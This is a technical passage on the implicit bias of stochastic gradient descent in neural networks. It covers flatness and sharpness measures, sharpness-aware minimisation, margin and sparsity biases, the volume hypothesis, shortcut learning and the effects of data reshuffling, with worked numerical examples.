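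Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more recent networks. They compared many pairs of networks trained for the same task with different settings. Their score, a rank correlation, is 1 if the sharper network always has the higher test error, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if it always has the lower error. A score of 0.3 means that the sharper network does worse in 65% of the pairs.

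| Networks | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP networks, tested on ImageNet | No useful relation |
| The same, tested on sketches and other unusual images | Negative: flatter networks did worse |
| 50 BERT language models, which differ only in the random seed | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, same data augmentation | Strongly positive |
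| ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, all together | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | No strong positive relation, −0.68 by one measure |

CLIP is an image model trained on pictures with captions, and 71 of the 72 networks are versions of it that other researchers had trained further on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The BERT models come closest to testing the effect of chance in training, because the seed determined only the starting weights of their new output layer and the order of the data. On one set of unusual sentences their error ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness did not predict which of them did well.

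For the CIFAR-10 experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each type and kept those with a training error of at most 1%, so they measured sharpness near a minimum, as the hypothesis requires. None of the twelve versions of the sharpness measure they tried reliably picked out the best network.

Sharpness may mostly reflect the learning rate. Training with a higher rate gave flatter networks, which fits the stability limits. A higher rate also helps ResNets trained from scratch, so for them flatness and accuracy go together. But fine-tuning CLIP with a high rate destroys useful features that the model learned from its much larger original data set, so the flatter networks do worse on unusual images.

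No single measure of flatness is likely to work for all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this in a model whose coefficient for each input is a product of two weights. With suitable rescaling, the average rise in loss after a small random change depends on the sum of the coefficients' sizes, while the worst rise depends on the largest one. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter than (½, ½, ½, ½) by the average measure (1 against 2) but sharper by the worst-case measure (1 against ½). Which generalises better depends on whether the true rule uses one input or all four.

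The search for a better measure continues. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flatness helps, training should improve when it seeks flat regions directly. Foret and co-authors designed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to do this. It aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance r of the current weights. Finding that highest point exactly would be expensive, so SAM takes one step of length r uphill and uses the gradient there to update the original weights:

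w ← w − η∇L(w + r∇L(w)/|∇L(w)|)

Each update needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the cost of training.

In the two-weight model, SAM moves towards the flattest solution even with clean labels and no sampling noise. GD stops on the curve uv = 1. SAM computes its gradient at a point a distance r up the side of the valley, where the error is about r√(u² + v²), so it keeps stepping from one side of the valley to the other. With η = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the imbalance u² − v² halves in about a thousand steps.

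SAM improves test accuracy in many settings, and Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as particularly useful for vision transformers. This is the strongest practical evidence for the flatness hypothesis, but flatness may not be the reason SAM works. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that networks trained with SAM, weight decay or data augmentation often ended at sharper minima than networks trained without them, and could still generalise better. It also found that learning a tighter boundary between two classes can make a minimum sharper even when the network classifies new points perfectly.

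*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) describes earlier work by Wen and co-authors on two-layer ReLU networks. In some cases, flat minima generalised badly but SAM still found solutions that generalised well. SAM's success there must depend on something besides low sharpness, perhaps the path it takes during training.

### When flatness means missing data

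Schliserman and colleagues also prove that flat minima can generalise poorly when the loss is convex and every local minimum is therefore global. Their strict definition of flatness requires the training loss to be zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

In their construction, each example is a row of random bits, one for each weight. The loss on an example depends only on m, the length of the vector made up of the weights whose bit is 1 and one additional weight that is included for every example. The loss is zero when m is at most ρ and (m − ρ)²/2 when m is larger.

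With 10 training examples, the input to a given weight has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being 0 in every example. If the model has 1,024 such weights, the chance that at least one of them never affects the training loss is about 63%. Setting that weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives zero training loss, which stays at zero after any change to the weights of length up to ρ. But that weight affects the loss on half of all new examples. With ρ = 0.5, the loss on each of those is 0.125.

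By contrast, setting only the additional weight to 0.5 gives zero loss on every example, old or new. Yet this minimum is sharp, because the loss increases when the weight exceeds 0.5. The bad solution looks flat only because the training data don't include examples that would expose its errors, and any measure based on the training loss can miss this.

Schliserman and colleagues construct cases where SAM converges to a sharp minimum although a flat one exists, and others where it fits the training data but generalises badly. In the same setting, GD and SGD with a suitable learning rate generalise as well as any method can. The SAM failures are worst cases that require the number of weights to grow exponentially with the number of examples, so 20 examples need more than a million weights. The cases where SAM converges to a sharp minimum also contain flat minima that generalise well.

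### The flattest regions of all

*Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studies GD with the largest steps that still let it converge. Its method doubles or halves the learning rate during training and allows temporary rises in the loss. In many runs, the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell to 2/K, where K is the number of classes, and stayed there.

For squared error averaged over K outputs, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least 2/K. Each bias in the last layer adds directly to one output, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to that bias is always 2/K, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any entry on its diagonal. With ten classes the lower bound is 0.2, which equals the stability limit 2/η at a learning rate of 10.

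Runs that reached the minimum within about 100 steps often stalled at chance accuracy. Their hidden layers received almost no gradient, and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues was close to 2, the amount the K biases contribute alone. The loss was flat because the network had almost stopped using its inputs. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so Galli and colleagues identify these points as saddles. When they kept the learning rate below K, training passed through slightly sharper regions and the stalled runs succeeded.

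In their main experiments, Galli and colleagues used about 5,000 images from each of four data sets and computed every gradient on the whole subset. The small training sets limit what the test accuracies can show, and Galli and colleagues say that larger experiments are needed. Full-batch training also excludes sampling noise, so these runs cannot show whether noise would move the weights into or out of such regions. In extra runs on the full data sets with batches of 256, one ResNet stalled for almost all of its training on photographs of house numbers, while a VGG network never reached the minimum sharpness.

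The stalled runs show that low sharpness is not enough for successful training, but they are weak evidence about the flatness hypothesis, which compares minima with similar training loss. Galli and colleagues' experiments with cross-entropy, where the lowest possible sharpness is 0 instead of 2/K, are more relevant. A small convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached very low training loss and sharpness. The same network trained by a method that sets the learning rate from the curvature achieved neither the lowest loss nor the lowest sharpness, but its test accuracy was 5 to 10 points higher. Galli and colleagues suggest that 5,000 images may be too few to represent the data well.

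## Does training favour simple solutions even without noise?

Training can favour some solutions without any noise. In the first example of a linear model with two weights, GD from zero ended at the exact solution nearest to its start. Suppose the single training example now has inputs (1, 2) and target 5, so that the model fits it perfectly whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

For squared error, the gradient is the model's error times the inputs, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). From (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and converge to (1, 2). This is the solution closest to zero, at a distance of 2.24, compared with 2.5 for (0, 2.5) and 5 for (5, 0).

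SGD ends at the same point, though noise and data order can change its route and speed. With any number of examples, the gradient of a batch is a weighted sum of the inputs in that batch, so weights that start at zero are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one exact solution has this form. It differs from every other solution by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, so by Pythagoras' theorem it is the shortest.

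A different update rule or starting point does change the solution. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so from (0, 0) it moves both weights equally and ends near (1.67, 1.67). GD and SGD from (10, 0) end at (9, −2). If the true weights are (1, 2), this solution gives 9 for the new input (1, 0), where the right answer is 1. It is a bad global minimum, with the lowest possible training loss but poor generalisation. SGD stays there because the example's gradient is zero.

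### The widest margin

Once a classifier trained with cross-entropy puts every example on the correct side of the decision boundary, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so there is no finite solution. The decision boundary then depends on the direction in which the weights grow.

Suppose a linear classifier has to separate a positive example at (1, 0) from a negative one at (0, −0.5), with a boundary through the origin. Any two positive weights classify both correctly. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, and it is largest when w₂ = 2w₁, with both examples 0.447 from the boundary. If the loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−w₂/2), gradient descent from zero with tiny steps gives

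w₁ = log(1 + t), w₂ = 2 log(1 + t/4)

| Time t | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 2 | 0.5 | 0.224 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 1.41 | 0.408 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 1.70 | 0.431 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 1.80 | 0.437 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | 0.447 |

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin from any starting point. The loss must be smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, like the logistic loss, and the learning rate must be below a stability limit. The weights converge to this direction because the examples nearest the boundary have exponentially larger gradients than the others, so they alone eventually determine it.

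The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all data sets the distance to the best direction shrinks much more slowly, as 1/log t. A run of ordinary length may therefore stop well short of the largest margin. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence also helps explain why test accuracy can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero.

The theorem is about full-batch GD, so the preference for a wide margin does not need noise. Noise would not change the limit in the example. SGD with one example per batch updates one weight at a time, and each weight gets about half the updates. This only subtracts a constant from each logarithm, so the ratio still approaches 2.

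Extending this to networks is harder. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The direction of its weights therefore matters as it does for a linear classifier, but its margin may have several local maxima, while a linear classifier has a single best direction. Aladrah and colleagues credit Chizat and Bach (2020) with describing the margins that gradient flow reaches in infinitely wide two-layer networks of this kind, and Cai and co-authors (2025) with a margin result for networks that are not homogeneous.

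### Sparse solutions from small starting weights

The starting weights have a subtler effect when a model multiplies weights together. As before, gradient flow on a product z = ab keeps the imbalance λ = a² − b² constant. Peyré (2026), in *Intrinsic dynamics of overparameterized dynamics*, shows that z then moves at a speed of

√(λ² + 4z²) × the slope of the loss with respect to z

If λ is large compared with z, the speed hardly depends on z, and training behaves like ordinary linear regression. If λ is close to zero, the speed is proportional to z, so a coefficient that becomes larger than the others grows faster and the gap widens.

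A diagonal linear network uses this effect. It is a linear model in which each coefficient is built from two weights, for example w = u² − v², which is the product of u + v and u − v. If every u and v starts at the same value β, all the coefficients start at zero and λ = 4β². Gradient flow on the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 then ends at these solutions:

| Starting value β | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
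| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.423 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 |

Large starting weights lead to the shortest solution, as before. Small ones lead towards (0, 2.5), which is sparse, meaning it uses only one of the inputs. Sparse solutions generalise well when only a few inputs matter, but if the true coefficients are (1, 2), large starting weights give the right answer.

Noise makes the solution sparser by shrinking the effective starting value. The product uv starts at β² and is a quarter of the imbalance λ, so SGD shrinks it just as label noise shrank the imbalance in the earlier two-weight model. If SGD draws an example with error e, and x is the input for that coefficient, one step multiplies uv by

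1 − 4η²e²x²

GD shrinks uv less, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel in the full gradient. If noise reduced uv from 1 to 0.01 for both coefficients, a network that started at β = 1 would end near the solution in the β = 0.1 row of the table.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed a continuous-time version of SGD on this model and proved that its solution always has better generalisation properties than that of gradient flow. They also found that the effect is stronger when the training loss converges more slowly, which fits the formula, because more squared error then accumulates. This is one of the clearest proofs that gradient noise can improve the solution, but it covers a linear model, and the noise strengthens a preference that small starting weights already produce.

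### Low rank, and why norms may not explain it

Something similar happens in matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries from the known ones. This is only possible if the matrix has some structure, such as low rank, which means that few of its rows are independent. If we write the unknown matrix as a product of two full-sized matrices and train both by gradient descent, nothing forces the product to have low rank. But Gunasekar and co-authors found that it tends to when the starting weights and learning rate are small. They conjectured that training finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, the strengths of its independent patterns.

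Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, disproved the idea that any norm could explain the preference in general. Their main example is a 2 × 2 matrix with three known entries and one missing entry, m:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | m | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any value of m fits the known entries. The nuclear norm and the other common norms are smallest at m = 0, and every norm is far above its minimum when m is very large. Yet the matrix gets closer to rank 1 as m grows. Its two singular values always multiply to 1, so at m = 100 they are about 100 and 0.01.

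They proved that gradient flow, from small random and suitably balanced starting weights, drives m towards infinity with probability at least one half. This happens because gradient flow never changes the sign of the product matrix's determinant, which starts out positive about half the time. For the determinant to stay positive, the top-left entry times the bottom-right entry must exceed the product of the other two. Once training has brought those two to 0.99 and the bottom-right entry to 0.01, the top-left entry must be more than 98.

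So training can lower the rank while increasing every norm. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank better describes what training favours, and they found a similar preference in experiments on tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a type of non-linear network. Gradient flow has no sampling noise, so noise does not cause this preference. The collapse of neurons described earlier also simplifies networks, but through noise.

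### Does the architecture do the work?

In the theorems so far, the preference for simple solutions comes from the training method. According to the volume hypothesis, the architecture matters more. Among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well may take up far more space than those that don't, so almost any search would find a good one.

A single unit that switches sharply between 0 and 1 can compute 14 functions of two binary inputs, and these take up unequal shares of parameter space. By the earlier calculation for dead ReLU units, the unit outputs 0 for all four input pairs with probability 13/48, and by symmetry it outputs 1 for all four with the same probability. These two constant functions therefore take up 54% of the space, and the other 12 share the rest.

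Differences in volume grow very quickly with the number of weights. With 100 weights, a region twice as wide in every direction has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the volume. This makes flat minima much easier for any search to find. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes earlier tests in which networks were trained partly on wrongly labelled data. The minima they reached generalised very badly and had much smaller volumes, as the hypothesis predicts. The paper also notes that many small minima could together take up more space than one large one.

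Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the hypothesis with guess-and-check, a method that draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With few training examples, the networks found this way had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. So did networks found by a search method that uses no gradients.

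In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the functions that SGD and random sampling find. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They repeated this a million times and recorded how each run labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. They also drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates choosing weights at random for a very wide network and keeping only those that fit the training data.

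The two methods largely agreed. They had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Agreement was similar for other optimisers, architectures and data sets.

Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of the preference for simple functions, though they also found smaller differences that depend on the optimiser and batch size. The evidence is strong for wide networks on easy tasks. Its main limits are that the random samples came from an approximation and that 100 test images distinguish functions only coarsely.

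### When random search falls short

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced Chiang and colleagues' result to poor starting weights. They trained 2,000 small image classifiers to tell 0 from 7 on 16 images. With each weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales each layer's weights according to the layer's size, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

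The large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every example correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradients are small and SGD nearly stops. All these networks fit the training images perfectly, so SGD reached worse global minima with one choice of starting weights than with another. The noise from using batches of two did not correct this within 60 epochs.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks that guess-and-check had found using a standard initialisation. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, and they ended up about as accurate as ordinary SGD-trained networks. Networks that generalise that well must therefore be rare among those with zero training error.

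They then varied the size of the networks. Widening them improved SGD but had little effect on random search, and SGD's solutions also had larger margins. Deepening them lowered the accuracy of random search, while SGD either got worse or stayed the same. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They did not compare SGD with GD, so these results do not isolate the effect of gradient noise.

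Their experiments were also very small. A classifier that guesses at random gets all 16 two-class examples right once in 65,536 attempts, but all 32 only once in about four billion. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided this limit by estimating how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1 and moved through the settings at random, flipping a few weights at a time. This random walk tends to reject moves to combinations it has already visited often. The more common a combination is, the more strongly the walk must avoid it to visit all combinations equally, so the strength of that avoidance gives an estimate of how common the combination is.

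They compared the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors to the accuracy that gradient training reached, on ten-class tasks. These are the results for their basic network:

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
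| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The gap between random sampling and gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of another team, which had used larger training sets and found support for the volume hypothesis.

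The conclusion depends partly on how one measures the gap. With 30 training images of digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as GD, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Training networks with binary weights on 600 examples is also far from ordinary practice.

GD had higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of 18 cases, across three architectures, two data sets and three sizes of training set. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence that noise does harm. But it means that the advantage over random sampling came from following the gradient, with or without noise.

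### When the simple solution is wrong

A preference for simple solutions is harmful if the data contain a simple rule that usually works but is not the right one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that SGD learns such a shortcut first. In the paper's model, each input has d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two bits differ (the XOR rule). The third bit matches the label in most examples but is not part of the rule, and the other bits are random.

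The shortcut has an advantage from the first step because the third bit predicts the label on its own, which gives its weight a clear gradient. Neither of the first two bits predicts anything by itself, as in the parity problems. In a two-layer ReLU network with small starting weights, both features then grow exponentially, but the XOR feature starts out smaller by a factor of about √d. With d = 10,000 bits, that is a factor of 100, ignoring logarithms.

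Later, the shortcut hinders learning of the XOR feature. Once the network confidently classifies the examples where the shortcut works, their gradients become tiny. The network can then learn the real rule only from the few exceptions, where the third bit is wrong.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, after about as many steps as SGD needs to learn XOR without a shortcut, the network is almost always right when the third bit matches the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't. The result requires the share of examples where they don't match to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. If that share is 1%, the network is still about 99% accurate on new data of the same kind, so an ordinary test set would hardly reveal that it relies on the third bit.

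Gradient noise neither causes nor prevents this. The proof requires batches much larger than d, so that each batch's gradient stays close to the average over all possible data, and this average gradient favours the shortcut. Full-batch GD on a large training set should therefore learn the shortcut too.

With more exceptions to the shortcut, the network can eventually learn the real rule. In simulations with 100 bits and 10 neurons, when the share of exceptions was large enough, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, while other neurons kept the shortcut.

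LaBonte and Muthukumar calculated how long the XOR feature takes to overtake the shortcut in a single idealised neuron that has already learned the shortcut. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a starting XOR weight of 0.01, their formula gives about 250 steps if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 1,200 steps if 1% are, and 8,100 if 0.1% are. The trend is more reliable than the numbers, because in a simulated network with 10% exceptions, the shortcut kept growing and the XOR feature stayed suppressed.

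## Does it matter in what order the data are shown?

Most of the theory so far assumes that SGD draws every example independently, so an epoch can use one example twice and another not at all. The chance that n independent draws miss a particular example is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 37% for any large data set. Practical training programs usually shuffle the data and go through all of it. Random reshuffling draws a new order every epoch, while single shuffling keeps the first order for the whole run. A program can also take the examples in their stored order, which may group them by class.

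The contradictory pair, with losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, shows what difference this makes. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step turns w into 0.9w + 0.1 or 0.9w − 0.1. With independent draws, the weight ends up fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23. A reshuffled epoch uses each example once, so over the whole epoch

w ← 0.81w ± 0.01

where the sign depends on which example came last. The two pulls of 0.1 nearly cancel. The variance at the end of an epoch settles at 0.01²/(1 − 0.81²), or 0.00029, a standard deviation of about 0.017. In the middle of each epoch the weight is still about 0.1 away from the minimum.

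If the order never changes, the leftover 0.01 has the same sign every time and accumulates, so the weight settles at 0.01/0.19, or about 0.053, on one side of the minimum. Reversing the order every other epoch does better than either, because successive leftovers largely cancel and the weight alternates between 0.0055 and −0.0055.

Real networks show the same effect. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026), many runs of a network trained on handwritten digits started from the same weights and used the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The runs that sampled without replacement stayed much closer together than those that sampled with replacement.

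### Longer epochs and sorted data

An epoch with two examples is unrealistically short. Suppose the training set holds 50 copies of each example. The table gives the typical distance of the weight from the minimum at the end of an epoch:

| Learning rate | With replacement | Reshuffled | Fixed order, classes alternating | Fixed order, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.208 | 0.053 | 0.990 |
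| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 0.246 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.00065 | 0.00050 | 0.025 |

At the highest learning rate, reshuffling hardly reduces the scatter. An example's effect on the weight fades within about ten steps, so only the last few examples matter, and those are nearly as random as independent draws. At a learning rate of 0.001, the weight barely moves during an epoch, so the effects of all 100 examples cancel almost completely, and reshuffling cuts the scatter by a factor of 34.

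Sorting the data by class is much worse. At a learning rate of 0.1, the 50 examples of the second class move the weight almost all the way to that class's own minimum, regardless of where it was after the first 50. The training loss there is 0.99, while the lowest possible is 0.5. Lowering the learning rate reduces the error, but even at 0.001 sorted data leave the weight farther from the minimum of the training loss than independent draws do.

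The alternating order does better than random reshuffling at all three rates because the running total of the pulls stays close to zero. A good order for a network would need the same property, which is harder to arrange because it requires each example's gradient in advance, and the gradients change as the weights move. One could choose the order using gradients from the previous epoch, but would have to store or summarise them.

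Batch normalisation adds a different problem. This common type of layer subtracts the batch mean from each signal and divides by the batch standard deviation, so the network's output for one example depends on the others in its batch. Suppose one class has inputs 1 and 2, the other has inputs 9 and 10, and a batch holds two examples. If the data are sorted, the batches are (1, 2) and (9, 10), and the layer turns both into (−1, 1), so the rest of the network cannot separate the classes. With the batches (1, 9) and (2, 10), the first class always becomes −1 and the second always 1.

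A random shuffle of these four examples produces the useless batches a third of the time. A run that shuffles only once could be stuck with them until the end, while a run that reshuffles every epoch would get them in only a third of its epochs. Larger random batches are very unlikely to have this problem, but if the data are sorted by class, it remains at any batch size smaller than a class.

### What the theorems guarantee

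For a long time researchers could see that reshuffling converged faster but could not prove it, because the draws within an epoch depend on one another. HaoChen and Sra (2018), in *Random Shuffling Beats SGD after Finite Epochs*, gave a proof for a finite number of epochs. After T single-example steps on n examples, the squared distance to the minimum is at most of the order of

1/T² + n³/T³

whereas the rate for ordinary SGD is 1/T. With k epochs, T = nk, and the second term becomes 1/k³. It falls below SGD's 1/(nk) once k exceeds √n, which is 100 epochs for 10,000 examples if we ignore constants and logarithms.

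The proof assumes that each example's loss is convex and smooth, that its Hessian changes gradually, and that the weights and gradients stay bounded. It also assumes that the average loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. A network's loss is not convex. HaoChen and Sra extend the result to some non-convex losses, but only those where a small gradient implies that the loss is close to its lowest value.

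When the data are sparse, so that each example affects only a few weights, they prove a faster rate, up to 1/T². Independent draws can miss the only example that affects a particular weight, whereas a reshuffled epoch includes every example. They also prove that no constant learning rate gives a rate better than 1/T unless the formula for the rate includes n. Their proof uses a problem of the same form as the contradictory pair.

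Safran and Shamir (2019), in *How Good is SGD with Random Shuffling?*, worked out how good each kind of order can possibly be. They found, for each one, a problem on which no constant learning rate does better than the limits below. The last two columns are for 10,000 examples, without constants:

| Order | Limit on the error after k epochs | 10 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replacement | 1/(nk) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
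| Random reshuffling | 1/(nk)² + 1/(nk³) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Single shuffling | 1/(nk²) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Worst fixed order | 1/k² | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |

Reshuffling every epoch is worth the extra work. Until the number of epochs exceeds the number of examples, a badly chosen fixed order is worse than drawing each example independently. These results apply to the weights at the end of the last epoch, on quadratic losses whose smallest and largest curvatures are similar.

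That last condition matters because reshuffling loses much of its advantage on badly conditioned problems, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, L/μ, is large. The rough reason is that the flattest direction needs about 1/(ημ) steps to converge, so k epochs are enough only if ηnk is at least 1/μ. But the pulls within an epoch cancel well only if ηn is below about 1/L. Meeting both conditions requires k to be at least L/μ, or 1,000 epochs for a ratio of 1,000. HaoChen and Sra's guarantee has a similar but stricter condition, that the number of epochs must exceed 6(1 + L/μ) times the logarithm of T. For a ratio of 100 and 10,000 examples, that is about 11,000 epochs.

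Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed a different restriction. For losses that are convex and smooth but may have flat directions, earlier guarantees for reshuffling required a learning rate below about 1/(nL). With 50,000 examples and L = 1, that is 0.00002, far smaller than anyone uses. Liu's proof allows rates up to 1/(6L). After K epochs the excess loss is at most of the order of

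D²/(ηnK) + ησ² × min(1, ηnL)

where D is the starting distance from the minimum and σ² is the variance of the examples' gradients there. The guarantee for independent draws is the same without the last factor, so reshuffling is never worse and becomes better when η falls below 1/(nL). The table for 100 examples fits this, with almost no gain at 0.1 and a large one at 0.001.

"Dominates" is a strong word for this result, because Liu compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors, ignoring constant factors, and the actual errors could compare differently on a given problem. If both methods use their best constant learning rate, reshuffling has a strictly better guarantee only after more than nL²D²/σ² epochs. With 50,000 examples and L, D and σ all equal to 1, that is 50,000 epochs. When a model can interpolate, σ is zero and the two guarantees are the same.

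### A drift that independent draws lack

Reshuffling also changes where the weights go on average. For two batches with losses A and B, the earlier calculation shows that a reshuffled epoch moves the weights slightly further than two full-batch steps towards places where the slopes of A and B are more similar. With independent draws, the sequences AA, AB, BA and BB are equally likely, and their average result matches two full-batch steps to the same accuracy. Reshuffling causes the drift by excluding AA and BB.

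Suppose two examples have losses (w − 1)²/2 and 3(w + 1)²/2, whose average is lowest at w = −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD with independent draws fluctuates around that point, while reshuffled SGD fluctuates around −0.54, where the examples' squared gradients are smaller on average. More generally, Lok, Sonthalia and Rebrova (2024) prove in *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling* that, for least squares, the average path under reshuffling matches the full-batch path to leading order in the learning rate but can end at a point that depends on the learning rate.

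Beneventano extends the idea to general losses. Let c be the learning rate times the number of steps in an epoch. In a flat direction, each epoch adds an average displacement of about

−c²u/(2n)

where u is half the slope, in that direction, of the examples' mean squared gradient. The push therefore lowers the variance of the gradients. Where the curvature times c is large, ordinary descent swamps the push, and reshuffled SGD behaves much like SGD with replacement. The modified loss for small steps covers only the case where that product is small everywhere. Beneventano needs the weights to move little during an epoch, which is easier to satisfy late in training, and a bounded third derivative. In the common training set-ups he lists, c ranges from 0.004 to 470.

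At a saddle point the full gradient is zero, but this push usually isn't. Once the push moves the weights slightly, the negative curvature multiplies their distance from the saddle by about e^(cλ) per epoch, where λ is the size of that curvature. The number of epochs needed to escape is therefore proportional to 1/λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 examples, batches of 100, a learning rate of 0.01 and u = 1, c is 1 and the push is 0.00005 per epoch. If λ = 0.1, the push alone takes the weights a distance of 1 from the saddle in about 77 epochs.

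Beneventano compares this with a time proportional to λ^−3.5 steps for SGD with replacement. That is a worst-case guarantee, however, and ordinary noise can be much faster. If the examples' gradients have a variance of 1 along the escape direction, SGD with replacement would typically cover the same distance in about 38 epochs, half the time, because its noise doesn't cancel. The drift should matter more when c is large. In a completely flat direction with u = 1, the drift needs 20,000 epochs to move the weights by 1 if c = 1, but only about 22 if c = 30.

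According to *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025), SGD with replacement penalises the same gradient variance as reshuffling does, and the strengths differ only by the factor (n − B)/(n − 1), which is about 0.997 for a batch of 128 out of 50,000 examples. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a single step with replacement is on average a GD step, but over many steps independent noise also produces a drift, as in the theorems on label noise. When the noise is proportional to the Hessian, those theorems give the same penalty as the modified loss for reshuffling.

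The model that outputs uv supports this, because its imbalance u² − v² shrinks under either kind of sampling. Beneventano trained this model on three examples with input 1 and targets 0, 1 and 2, and found that reshuffled SGD reached the flattest minimum faster than SGD with replacement and fluctuated less around it. The order hardly affects how fast the imbalance shrinks, so much of that advantage probably came from the smaller fluctuations.

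### Escape from a bad minimum

Beneventano also tested whether reshuffling can get a network out of a local minimum. He trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on a W-shaped set of points. GD reached a bad local minimum in fewer than 400 steps and stayed there. Reshuffled SGD, started from that point with the same learning rate, moved along a flat region for a while as the largest Hessian eigenvalues fell, then dropped quickly to a global minimum. At batch sizes of 1 and 2, SGD with replacement also escaped, but later and with larger swings.

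This is direct evidence that sampling noise can free a network from a bad minimum that GD could not leave. The evidence comes from one small network on artificial data, though, and the theory doesn't strictly cover it, because the slope of a ReLU network's loss jumps whenever a unit switches on or off for some example. The escape also depends on conditions that some other stuck networks don't meet. The examples' gradients must still differ at the minimum, and their variance must decrease along some direction in which the weights are free to move. The weights of a dead ReLU unit, for example, can't escape this way because their u is zero.

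The drift can also make reshuffled SGD stall where GD would not, at points where the drift exactly balances the slope of the training loss. Beneventano's theory describes the drift at each point but not where training ends up, because the drift is not in general the slope of any fixed penalty.

### How much do runs differ?

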